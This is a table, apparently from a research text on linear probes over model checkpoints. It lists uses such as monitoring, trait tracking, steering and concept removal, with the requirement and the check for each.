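| Monitoring with labels at each update | Decodability at the current checkpoint, with a threshold set there | Fresh probe's detection and false-positive rates on new examples |
| Monitoring without new labels | The old ranking and threshold still work, or the concept is decodable and a suitable map and threshold are available | Error rates of the frozen or mapped probe on stored prompts |
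| Tracking a trait's strength | Readings on a common scale, with a stable relation to behaviour | Frozen and fresh readings with anchors, checked against behaviour |
| Steering | A direction that changes behaviour at the current checkpoint | Effect on behaviour, compared with a random direction of the same size |
| Removing a concept | The deleted directions contain all of its linear signal at the current checkpoint | Fresh probe after deletion, plus a behavioural test if behaviour is the target |
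| Training signal | The concept stays decodable and the probe in use still reads it | Separate fresh probe and behavioural test |
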